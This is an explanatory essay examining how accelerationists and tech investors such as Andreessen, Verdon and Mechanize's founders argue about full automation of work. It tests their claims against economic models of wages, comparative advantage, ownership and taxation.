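# Accelerationists and tech investors on automating all human work

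## Who welcomes the automation of all work, and what do they believe?

Since about 2022, a small group of technologists and investors, many of them in or near San Francisco, has argued that companies should develop artificial intelligence as fast as they can and let it take on whatever work it can do. They expect the resulting wealth to outweigh any lost jobs. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is the most prominent. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, helped start the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The most literal version of the idea comes from Mechanize, a company that three AI researchers founded in 2025 to automate the entire economy.

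Full automation means that machines can do every paid task at lower cost than a person. The definition concerns ability and price, so a country could reach full automation and still employ human judges or nurses, because voters had reserved those jobs for people or because customers would pay extra for a human. The definition also assumes current wages. A translator who charges $200 a day and loses her clients to software can offer to work for $100, but how far she can cut her rate depends on wages and the cost of living as much as on the software.

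The enthusiasts all want faster AI, but they disagree about what will happen to human work. In his 2023 essays, Andreessen denies that AI will end it. The founders of Mechanize expect AI to end it and wages to collapse, and they welcome the prospect. Verdon measures a civilisation's progress by the energy it captures and uses, so the share of work done by humans hardly matters to him. Proof that AI will drive wages towards zero would refute Andreessen and confirm half of what Mechanize's founders predict, but it would not affect Verdon's view.

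### The investor and the start-up

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made an early web browser, and later Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. In 2023 he published *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he argues that better machines create new jobs by raising demand, and that people are meant to be useful.

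Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize in April 2025. All three came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and that Besiroglu co-founded. He announced Mechanize on X and said its goal was "the full automation of all work", according to Slashdot's *Famed AI Researcher Launches Controversial Startup to Replace All Human Workers Everywhere*. At a San Francisco event covered in Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), he said he wanted this to happen "as fast as possible".

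Mechanize set out to supply data, tests and digital environments for training AI workers, a more modest product than its slogan suggested. Each environment simulates part of a job. The AI model receives a task, such as fixing a fault in a large program, and the tools an engineer would have. An automatic check scores the result, and the developer uses many such scores to train the model by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The founders started with software engineering, which suits the method because a test can check whether code works. Kevin Roose of the New York Times doubted that the method would work for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure. *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, expressed the same doubt but described some of the founders' arguments as worth a closer look.

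Mechanize estimated the size of its market by adding up the wages employers now pay, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, which is more than half of everything the world produces. If machines did the same work for a tenth of the price, their sellers would collect a tenth of the money unless demand grew, so the estimate shows the company's ambition better than it predicts revenue. Mechanize's backers include Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the Google computer scientist Jeff Dean, according to HackSignal's *AI Startup Mechanize Sparks Controversy with Vision of Full Work Automation*.

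People who worry about AI criticized the launch. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Other X users questioned Epoch AI's integrity.

Mechanize now builds environments for training and testing the most advanced language models, and its customers include the leading AI laboratories. It has advertised technical jobs paying $300,000 to $500,000 a year, including one for an engineer to write tests that detect misbehaving models and another for a "puzzle maker" to invent problems that current models cannot solve.

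All of these advocates stand to gain from what they recommend. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, Mechanize's founders own part of a business that sells to AI laboratories, and Verdon runs Extropic, which designs computer chips for AI and had raised $14.1 million by the end of 2023. Their financial stake is a reason to check their claims, but it does not make the claims false. It also explains little about their views, since Andreessen and Mechanize's founders have the same kind of stake in AI and make opposite predictions about jobs. The stake matters more when considering who would benefit, because people who own AI companies would still have an income in a world without wages, and most people do not own any.

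### How e/acc began

Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, he called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and the replies ranged from enthusiasm to bafflement. The name made fun of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. In early 2023 Verdon and his co-founder, who writes as bayeslord, described how effective accelerationism began in an audio discussion with Andreessen and Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit. According to a rough transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* on diyhpl.us (2023), a handful of people had been talking in the small hours, sometimes to an audience of twenty. Bayeslord said they were too busy to write long essays, so they published only the basic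 principles, which turned out to give critics less to attack.

Verdon described e/acc as a revolt by talented engineers against the bureaucracy of big technology companies. He also wanted to spread optimism as virally as AI doom had spread, because some of his friends had read so much about doom that they had become depressed about the future. Bayeslord's motive was more political. He had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on technologies that could destroy civilisation, interpreted it as recommending worldwide surveillance as the remedy, and feared that governments would agree.

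Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Fortune (2023) wrote that month that the movement's members believe the only ethically justifiable course is to advance technology almost regardless of the consequences.

### The argument from physics

The fullest statement of the theory is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord published in July 2022. They describe it as a quickly put together list of points, and it covers topics from the origin of life to AI regulation in a couple of pages.

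They begin with dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows through matter, as sunlight flows through the surface of the Earth, England proposes that the matter tends to settle into arrangements that absorb the energy well and give it off again as heat. Life would be one such arrangement. The mathematics behind this comes from a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. For a process in contact with surroundings at temperature T,

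P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat that the process releases and k is a constant of nature. A process that releases ten times kT of heat is about 22,000 times likelier to happen than to happen exactly in reverse.

From this, Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts more of it into entropy. That goes further than the theorem, which compares a process with its own reversal. Comparing two different futures also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each one, and that can't be worked out from heat alone. Burning coal would release a great deal of heat, for example, yet coal has lain in the ground for about 300 million years.

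The rest of the theory climbs from physics to economics:

- Living things copy themselves, and more copies use up free energy faster. Evolution is therefore a special case of the physical tendency.
- Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation, since a creature that spots patterns can find resources within its own lifetime.
- Companies and states are "meta-organisms", made of many agents, which compete for resources. Capitalism moves the resources towards those that are useful to civilisation, and so it is itself a form of intelligence.

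Jezos and bayeslord credit this view of capitalism to the British philosopher Nick Land. The movement also took the word *techno-capital* from him, which refers to markets and technology seen as one self-reinforcing process of growth.

Their case against regulation rests on a theorem from biology. Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. The same arithmetic applies to companies. If three firms of equal size grow by 0, 5 and 10 per cent a year, the fastest becomes a larger part of the whole, and after one year average growth has risen from 5 to about 5.16 per cent. If all three had grown at 5 per cent, the average would have stayed the same. On this account, regulators slow improvement by making firms and technologies more alike. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators work from crude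 models of a chaotic system and could not steer it well even if they could observe all of it.

The arithmetic is correct, but Fisher's "fitness" is a rate of reproduction, and in the example it is a rate of growth. A rise in the average doesn't show how the slowest firm's employees are faring or whether the fastest firm makes anything that benefits people.

e/acc holds that people should help the process along. It "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'", towards larger and cleverer civilisations that find and use more energy. Humans are not guaranteed a place in them. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and Jezos counts himself among the "post-humanists", who think that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. They compare the wish to keep intelligence human with the old belief that the Sun goes round the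 Earth.

### What e/acc has to say about work

The notes contain nothing about jobs, wages or a basic income, and job loss did not come up in the 2023 discussion with Andreessen. This gap is surprising for a movement with a reputation for wanting machines to take over, but it follows from what Verdon has chosen to measure.

Guillaume Verdon explained why he chose energy as his measure in a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He thinks effective altruists measure pleasure and suffering, and that a person could score well on such a measure by scrolling through TikTok for ever. He also rejects money, because its value shifts. Energy is physical and, he thinks, hard to cheat. He prefers the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives from its star, and a Type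 II civilisation uses the star's whole output. For the Earth, Type I is roughly 170,000 terawatts, and humanity now uses about 20. A factory that replaces all its workers with robots moves up this scale if it uses more power than before, whatever happens to the workers.

Verdon came closest to giving a view on employment when Fridman asked whether AI would replace humans. "There might be a lot of workers that are AI," he said, and people might "dilute" themselves, but they would gain far more growth and prosperity by combining with the machines. He thinks humans will most likely augment themselves with AI and exist alongside other AI systems not derived from biology. He was not convinced that AI alone would displace humans combined with machines.

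Full automation would rule out the partnership between people and machines that Verdon hopes for. If a machine can do every paid task more cheaply than a person, an employer has no commercial reason to keep the person. Verdon may be right that full automation is far off, but he gave Fridman no argument that it will never happen, and the founders of Mechanize are trying to bring it about.

His advice to individuals has the same weak point. In the diyhpl.us transcript, he urges engineers to leave their employers and build companies, and says that whoever creates something useful for the techno-capital machine will get a reward from it. This was reasonable enough as career advice in 2023, but under full automation, people who have only their labour to sell would have nothing useful to offer and so would get no reward.

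Verdon's views on ownership are relevant to how people would support themselves without wages. His great fear is that a few companies and the government will together control AI. So he defends open-source models, wants as many people as possible to have computing power, and told Fridman that people must be able "to own a piece of the future". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) raised with him the idea of a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American right to bear arms, and a more recent interview for the documentary *Machine God* also covers the centralisation of power. If wages did vanish, widespread ownership would matter a great deal, because income from property would be the main kind left. But Verdon argues for it as a guard against tyranny, and has not explained how a cleaner or a clerk could acquire enough computing power to live on.

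He shows little enthusiasm for state redistribution. He told Fridman that he prefers capitalism to giving the government all the money and letting it decide, and he defended billionaires as proven allocators of capital. He likened their power to "proof-of-stake voting", a system in some cryptocurrencies that gives more say to those who hold more coins. That remark would fit poorly with support for a large basic income, though he was not discussing one.

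### Does the direction of the universe show what is good?

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that statements about what is do not by themselves imply what ought to be. A reader made the same point in a comment beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Suppose your mother has cancer, and her doctor declines to treat it because the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. He explains the nitrogen cycle in detail, but even if his science is flawless, it gives her no reason to go without treatment.

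Verdon's answers to this kind of criticism are in tension with each other. One is that nobody can opt out. He told Fridman that people obey gravity whether or not they believe in it, and that thermodynamics is also "there whether we like it or not". But people who obey gravity don't conclude that falling is good, and they build stairs and aeroplanes. Verdon also allows that his law is only statistical, and he believes in what Land's followers call hyperstition, the power of a belief to make itself true. He warned in the 2023 discussion that pessimists could keep humanity from ever reaching the stars. If they could, then people do have a choice about growth and need a reason to choose it.

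On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he supplies the missing premise. He says the process that produced us "is good and we should keep it going", and calls this the core thesis of e/acc. The position is not illogical, but it rests on a value judgement that thermodynamics doesn't support. It gives someone who cares more about human lives than about energy use no reason to change their mind.

Verdon also makes two arguments that do not depend on physics. The first is that a civilisation must "grow or die", which, if true, would give anyone who wants to survive a reason to favour growth. But the survivors might not be us, since he is content for intelligence to leave the human body behind. The second is that we have a duty to the future humans whom a larger civilisation could support. This is a serious and ordinary moral argument, but it is an equally strong reason to make sure that there are humans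 in that future.

Critics sometimes take e/acc's post-humanism to mean that its supporters would not mind if AI killed everybody. A defender in *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, a LessWrong discussion, calls this a smear, because Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness is worth less. The defender says the real disagreement is over whether markets will keep AI in line with human wishes. Verdon strongly trusts markets to do so. He argues that companies run the AI systems customers find useful, which selects for obliging machines much as people once bred dogs from wolves. But this depends on humans being the customers. People who had lost their wages and owned nothing could buy little, so their wishes would have little influence on which systems companies ran.

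### What Andreessen took from it

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. *Reason* quotes the phrase alongside criticism from less sympathetic readers, one of whom called the Jezos account "unhinged". Andreessen also adopted Land's idea of the techno-capital machine, the call to accelerate, and the conviction that people who want to slow AI down are seeking control.

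"I'm not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist, you tell me," he said in the 2023 discussion, and then gave his own reasons for acceleration. He saw stagnation as the problem since the 1970s. He argued that slow growth deprives people of gains in welfare and makes politics more hostile, because groups that cannot all get richer fight over what there is. He asked whether that was effective accelerationism, and Verdon said he had it exactly right.

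Yet hardly any of this is in the founding notes. Andreessen wants growth because it makes people better off, and he sees a civilisation's energy use as a means to that. Later in the same conversation, he summarised Land's darker theory, in which the machine has its own goals and has enslaved mankind, and sided with the view that the process is "actually good". In the manifesto, however, he insists that the machine works for us. Andreessen and Verdon also disagree about what AI is. In his essays, Andreessen treats AI as a tool that people own and control, and he says it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Verdon, by contrast, asked Fridman why only biological intelligences should have free speech.

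Verdon's case for acceleration would still hold if human employment ended, since energy use could keep rising. Andreessen, however, has promised that ordinary people will be better off and has also rejected a basic income, so he needs them to keep earning. His case for acceleration therefore depends on the economic claim that AI will leave them something to sell.

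## Does Andreessen show that AI cannot put people out of work?

Andreessen defends the claim that AI cannot put people out of work most fully in a few pages of his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He starts by saying that people have predicted the end of human work since the mechanical loom, and he recalls two recent scares, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. Yet by late 2019, he writes, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

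Andreessen thinks the pessimists keep committing the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that people lose whatever work machines take on. He argues that new technology lets firms produce more with less, which lowers prices. Customers then spend the savings on other things, and other firms hire people to provide them. If a household spends $100 a week on food and the price halves, it can eat as well as before and have $50 left for haircuts and holidays, so a farmhand who lost his job to a tractor may find one in a hotel. Andreessen quotes Milton Friedman's remark that human wants are endless, and concludes that this process never ends.

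Andreessen makes a separate argument about pay. In a competitive market, employers pay for marginal productivity, the value of the output that one more worker adds. Better tools raise that value, and an employer who won't raise pay to match will lose the worker to a rival.

Andreessen himself says that all this is in standard textbooks. He then responds to the objection that AI, unlike the loom, could replace everyone. If machines did replace "literally all existing human labor", he argues, productivity would soar, prices would fall almost to zero and consumers could buy far more. Entrepreneurs would found new industries and "employ as many people and AI as they could". If AI took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat, raising employment and wages further and leading towards a material utopia, which he says we would be lucky to get.

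### The argument from regulation

Three months earlier, Andreessen had reached the same conclusion for a different reason. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* he set aside the textbook arguments because he expected regulation to stop AI first. He wrote that technology pushes prices down in lightly regulated industries, such as consumer electronics. In education, health care and housing, licensing, cartels and government controls keep technology out, and prices climb. The expensive sectors therefore take up a growing share of the economy, and he thought they were heading for 99 per cent of it. He concluded that AI "is already illegal for most of the economy", so it cannot raise overall unemployment "even if the Luddite arguments are right this time".

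This is a weak defence, because a hospital can automate its billing office even though medical licensing stops software from practising as a doctor. Rising prices don't prove that regulation is to blame either, since prices can rise without it. A string quartet still needs four players, as it did in 1800, so concert tickets get more expensive as wages rise elsewhere.

A larger problem is that the argument holds only while the regulation lasts, and Andreessen wants it removed. In the June essay he complains that governments are keeping AI out of these same sectors. If they stop, his claim that AI won't cause unemployment will depend on whether his economic reply to the Luddites is right.

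### Who would do the new work?

Anyone who predicts mass unemployment simply because machines are doing more commits the lump-of-labour fallacy, which wrongly assumes that the amount of work is fixed. But even if the amount of work grows, people may not be the ones who do the extra work. In the past they did it because the machines of the day could not. A tractor, for example, can't cut hair or keep accounts. An AI that could do every existing job would probably be able to learn many of the new ones.

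Andreessen's wording allows for AI to take the new jobs, since his entrepreneurs hire "people and AI". Someone starting a new industry would compare the cost of the two, and under full automation AI is cheaper by definition. People would then hold the new jobs at today's wages only until AI learned to do them. If that took twenty years, a displaced worker could have half a career before being displaced again, but if it took a week, new jobs could keep appearing forever without giving anyone steady work.

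His argument about pay also has a gap. A warehouse that ships 10,000 parcels a day with 100 packers handles 100 parcels per worker. If robots take over the packing and two people mind them, the figure rises to 5,000. But a third minder would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one. Output per worker has risen fiftyfold, but on Andreessen's own theory pay depends on how much an extra worker adds, which has fallen to zero.

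### Comparative advantage

He made a better argument, in only a few lines, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He wrote that comparative advantage in a properly free market "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the principle that even a producer who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from surgery.

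The same can hold between machines and people. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or cook 5 meals. The machine is better at both, but each meal it cooks means two fewer reports. Each meal the person cooks means only a fifth of a report less, so the person should cook.

Her pay depends on the cost of renting the machine, R dollars an hour. As long as machines cook some of the meals, competition sets the price of a meal at R/50 and the price of a report at R/100. Her five meals sell for R/10, ten times what she would get for her one report. If R is $10, she earns $1 an hour. If R falls to $1, her pay falls to 10 cents, but a meal now costs 2 cents and a report costs 1 cent. She keeps her job, and an hour's pay still buys five meals or ten reports, so she can afford as many machine-made goods as before.

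This result shows that better and cheaper machines don't have to leave people with nothing to do, but it holds only under certain conditions.

For the argument to hold, wages must be free to fall. Hiring the cook at 10 cents an hour would be illegal in the United States, where the federal minimum wage is $7.25. Andreessen does specify a properly free market, but seven months earlier he had described most of the American economy as the opposite. Nor will anyone hire the cook if supervising her costs more than 10 cents an hour. Charles Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, compares workers to horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. He sees no economic law that guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level.

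People with scarce skills can lose a lot even when the cook loses nothing. Imagine a specialist who writes one report an hour and sells each for the price of 20 meals. Once machines write reports, each is worth only half a meal. Her best option is to switch to cooking, where she can make five meals an hour, so her hourly pay drops from 20 meals to five.

### When people and machines need the same land

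The example has also left out everything that people and machines might compete for. Suppose that cooking requires a kitchen, that kitchens are scarce, and that one costs K dollars an hour whoever uses it. A machine's 50 meals must now cover R + K, so a meal costs (R + K)/50. The person sells five meals and pays for her kitchen, which leaves her with

pay = (R + K)/10 − K = R/10 − 9K/10.

If K is 10 cents and R is $10, she earns 91 cents and a meal costs about 20 cents, so an hour's work buys four and a half meals. When R falls to $1, she earns 1 cent and a meal costs 2.2 cents. The same fall in the price of machines, which did her no harm before, now cuts her real wage (what her pay can buy) by about 90 per cent.

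She could earn the same by writing one report an hour for a cent, and she will switch if kitchens get any more expensive. At a kitchen rent of $4, a meal costs 10 cents and she must write reports for ten hours to buy one. She still has a job, so comparative advantage has kept employment high, as Andreessen promised. But since he rejects a basic income, he also needs jobs to pay enough to live on.

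Economists who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human work, have reached similar results with formal models. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. In the example without kitchens, a machine cooks the person's five meals in six minutes, so she earns the rent on six minutes of machine time. Restrepo also finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero. The cook's share would be about 9 per cent with one machine per person and 0.1 per cent with a hundred. He still expects average wages to be higher after AGI than before, "if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Kitchens, farmland and electricity are scarce too, so that condition does not hold.

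The economics blogger Noah Smith is more hopeful. His *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that people could keep good jobs if something limits AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or a cap on the energy and land that data centres may use. In the formula, this would help by keeping R high and K low. But Andreessen wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", which would remove the limits that Smith relies on. Andreessen could reply that boundless energy would make K fall too. That might be true for electricity, but it's harder to see how it would be for land.

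In a lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek says there are many reasons to expect wages to fall faster than even energy prices, and that food takes a lot of energy to produce. He also thinks the number of jobs is the wrong measure, because the market will hire people who will work for any wage, and a fall in demand for their labour will eventually show up as lower pay. Andreessen could therefore be right about employment and still be wrong about the prosperity he expects to come with it. He discussed crashing wages himself in a January 2025 post.

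### The dispute in 2026

Andreessen and his firm have continued to cite the fallacy. In March 2026 he shared a text about it written by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In May his colleague David George published *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026), the firm's most detailed version of the argument so far.

George relies mainly on history. Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 per cent by 2017. Farm output almost tripled over that time, and the workers moved into factories, shops and offices. After the spreadsheet arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies have roughly half the staff they had in 2000, but the pay of those who remain has risen from 87 per cent of the average wage to 99 per cent. George says that those who left found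 work elsewhere. His evidence is that about the same share of the population has a job as in 2000, after adjusting for age, but that figure covers the whole economy and doesn't show what happened to the travel agents.

George concedes that AI will eliminate some roles and that the transition may be painful. But he says the jobs apocalypse "only works" if human wants freeze just as intelligence becomes cheap. That is wrong, because it could also happen if wants kept growing and machines met them. George expects automation to move people into more advanced work, as it did with the bookkeepers, but he gives little reason to think that AI won't be able to do that work too.

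Korinek had made this objection three months earlier, at a New York Times round table. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports him as saying that if AI advances only modestly, the old pattern of disruption and adaptation may return. But if developers build AGI, he said, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution". He argued that wages rose because labour has been the economy's scarcest ingredient for centuries, and that machines able to replace workers would end that scarcity. The economist David Autor added that even the first Industrial Revolution took about five decades, longer than most careers, to start raising working-class living standards.

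### What the employment figures can settle

George also appeals to current data, and in May 2026 most of it supported him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*, lists the main studies. In a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90 per cent of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. The Census Bureau found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases. The Yale Budget Lab described the labour market as largely stable.

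The exception was young people, and their position has since worsened. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

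Employers have mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than laying them off. Young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where AI complements the worker. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

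So far, the figures support Andreessen on total employment but give young office workers a reason to worry. They are much weaker evidence about full automation, because AI was nowhere near it in the period they cover. According to Lichtenberg, the best systems in March 2026 could complete only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in one test to a professional standard.

We also can't assume the trend will continue. In a simulation from Korinek's lecture, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and then they plummet. He stresses that the threshold depends on the assumptions, but a small invented economy shows how such a reversal can happen. In it, making one product takes ten different tasks, and 100 workers and 420 machines can each do one task a day.

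| Tasks that machines can do | Products a day | Pay per worker, in products | Products that go to machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 52 | 0.1 | 42 |

When machines can do up to eight of the ten tasks, the number of workers limits output. Some machines stand idle, so their owners compete the rent down to zero, and the workers collect all the gains. When machines can do nine tasks, the remaining task needs only 52 of the 100 workers. The other 48 have to do work that machines can also do, for what it costs to rent a machine. Any of them would take one of the 52 jobs that machines can't do, so pay falls there too.

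Every worker has a job in every row of the table. In the first three rows, employment holds steady and wages rise, as Andreessen predicts, so an economist tracking those two figures would have no warning of the fourth. It would be more useful to track how long people keep new kinds of work before AI can do them.

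## If wages collapsed, would cheap goods and shared wealth make up for it?

Andreessen and the founders of Mechanize give different reasons for thinking that people could live well if wages collapsed. Andreessen argues that everything would be cheap. In January 2025 he posted on X that if AI crashes wages, then "logically, necessarily" productivity must also soar and prices must fall almost to zero. He promised "everything you need and want for pennies", according to Landymore's *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*.

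Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), write in *Life after work* that full automation could push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. They still think it will probably make most people "vastly better off", because people also get income from investments, property and the state.

The two forecasts conflict. A wage is below subsistence when it can't buy enough food and shelter, so the definition already accounts for falling prices. If wages fall that low, cheaper goods will not have compensated people who live on wages alone.

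### A household after the crash

Andreessen's argument is strong for goods that machines make from cheap materials, since their prices would fall along with wages, as the price of the cook's meals did. But households also need things that machines can't easily make more of.

Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year and spends $20,000 on housing and $40,000 on everything else. If wages and the prices of machine-made goods both fell by 95 per cent but housing costs stayed the same, the household would earn $3,000. Its other goods would cost $2,000, leaving $1,000 to cover $20,000 in housing costs.

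The household could cover the missing $19,000 with income from investments. At a 5 per cent return, it would need $380,000 of assets. If automation raised returns tenfold, $38,000 would be enough. So even if Andreessen is right about most prices, this household depends on investment income, which Mechanize's founders are counting on.

Housing might get cheaper too, because robots could build homes and people without jobs would not have to live near an employer. Trammell and Patel point out in their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, that the $411,000 price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But a household with a mortgage would owe the same dollar amount after its wages fell. Andreessen's own argument about regulation also implies that housing would stay expensive. In March 2023, he saw the country heading for wall-sized televisions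 that cost $100 and college degrees that cost $1 million (Mollman, 2023).

### What the models assume about wages

A single equation in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) shows why wages could fall while the economy grows:

Y = A F(K, L + M).

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is the number of workers, and M is the number of machines that can do anything a worker can. Because the equation adds L and M, an extra worker adds exactly as much output as an extra machine. As the number of machines grows, each additional machine or worker adds less. Total output still rises, and the paper concludes that "a small sliver" of the increase could compensate the workers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) likewise finds that wages equal what capital earns after the late plunge Korinek described in his lecture.

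Restrepo's more hopeful result about average wages holds if only computing power and human skill are scarce. It rests on a thought experiment in which 1 per cent of workers move into a zone without AI, where they produce as much as they did before AGI. In an efficient economy, this move can't raise total output, so the workers must already be adding at least as much outside the zone. In a competitive market, they earn what they add.

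But the zone would need fields and power stations. If AI companies could outbid its residents for them, the old way of life would become more expensive. Restrepo accepts that his proof would then fail. He replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that total income from wages and such resources would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". The population as a whole does own them, but a tenant doesn't own the land and could get poorer even as total income rose.

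Wages might also hold up because some work stays hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions so that physical work, such as moving around and handling objects, needs far more computing power than mathematics. If the requirement is high enough, people keep those jobs for a long time and labour keeps a share of national income. This suggests that full automation may arrive late, but gives little reason to expect wages to hold up once it has arrived.

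### Who owns the machines?

Barnett and colleagues argue that most families already own some capital, such as a pension fund or a home, and that even a little would pay for a comfortable retirement in a much richer world. They admit that people with almost none "may live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve", but think this risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

About 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or have debts larger than their assets, according to Trammell and Patel, and in 2022 some 42 per cent held no shares. The poorer half of American households own 1 per cent of household-held public stock, while the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent.

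About half of poorer households' wealth is in property, usually all or part of their own home. Trammell and Patel call a cheap house "almost uniquely ill-suited" to profit from automation, because nobody needs it to make robots, chips or energy. So a fall in housing costs would help tenants but shrink many homeowners' main asset. They would still have somewhere to live, but they could not sell or borrow against the house to pay for much else.

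The hope that small savings would be enough also depends on very high returns. Suppose a family owns ten robots worth $1,000 each, and over a year the robots build five more. The family then has 50 per cent more robots, but if the price of a robot has dropped to $700, the fifteen are worth $10,500, a return of only 5 per cent in money. Trammell made a similar point in a conversation with Patel in June 2026, although he also thought that in a fast-growing economy, "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people". If the robots' products are also getting cheaper, $10,500 buys more of them than it did before, but no more of a home whose price hasn't changed.

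Trammell and Patel's main concern is inequality. In the past, they argue, inequality was partly self-correcting, because extra machinery was worth less without extra people to operate it, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich invested more, returns fell and wages rose. Once machines can operate other machines, nothing forces returns down, and those who save the most keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

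High returns would make wealth gaps grow much faster. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests all its income while the other spends half. The first family would become ten times as rich as the second in about 96 years at a 5 per cent return, but in only about 13 years at 50 per cent.

This doesn't refute Mechanize's founders, who claim only that most people will be better off. The family that spends half its income still gets 25 per cent richer every year at the higher return. But a family that starts with no wealth earns no return, and without wages it can't begin to save, so it would have to rely on the state.

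### Could the government pay everyone $150,000?

Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in GDP a "very conservative estimate" of what full automation could bring. If tax revenue grew in proportion, they write, the United States could fix the funding of Social Security (its state pension system), lower the retirement age to 18, and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

The multiplication is right. Federal revenue in the 2026 fiscal year was $5.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), and ten times that is $54 trillion. Paying roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $40.5 trillion. The remaining $13.5 trillion would have to cover everything else, compared with total federal spending of $7.40 trillion now.

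The argument's weak point is its assumption that tax revenue would keep pace, because the government mainly taxes pay. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) puts receipts for the first seven months of the fiscal year at $3.32 trillion. About 67 per cent was withheld tax, most of which employers deduct from wages, and about 6 per cent was corporate income tax. If wages vanished, the government would lose most of the withheld tax.

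The income would instead go to the owners of the machines. Capital now receives about 40 per cent of national income. If it received all the income of an economy ten times larger, capital income would grow 25-fold, and tax revenue from it might grow as much. The table shows how much difference this would make at today's prices.

| What happens to federal taxes | Revenue | Per adult, with nothing left for other spending |
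|---|---|---|
| All of them grow tenfold | $54 trillion | $200,000 |
| Withheld taxes vanish and the rest grow tenfold | $18 trillion | $66,000 |
| Withheld taxes vanish and the rest grow 25-fold | $44 trillion | $164,000 |

In the last case the government could just about afford the $150,000. It would have about $4 trillion left, close to what it now spends each year on health care, defence and interest on its debt, based on the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). The estimate is generous because it assumes that customs duties also grow 25-fold, but it is not absurd if the government can collect the money from people who own capital.

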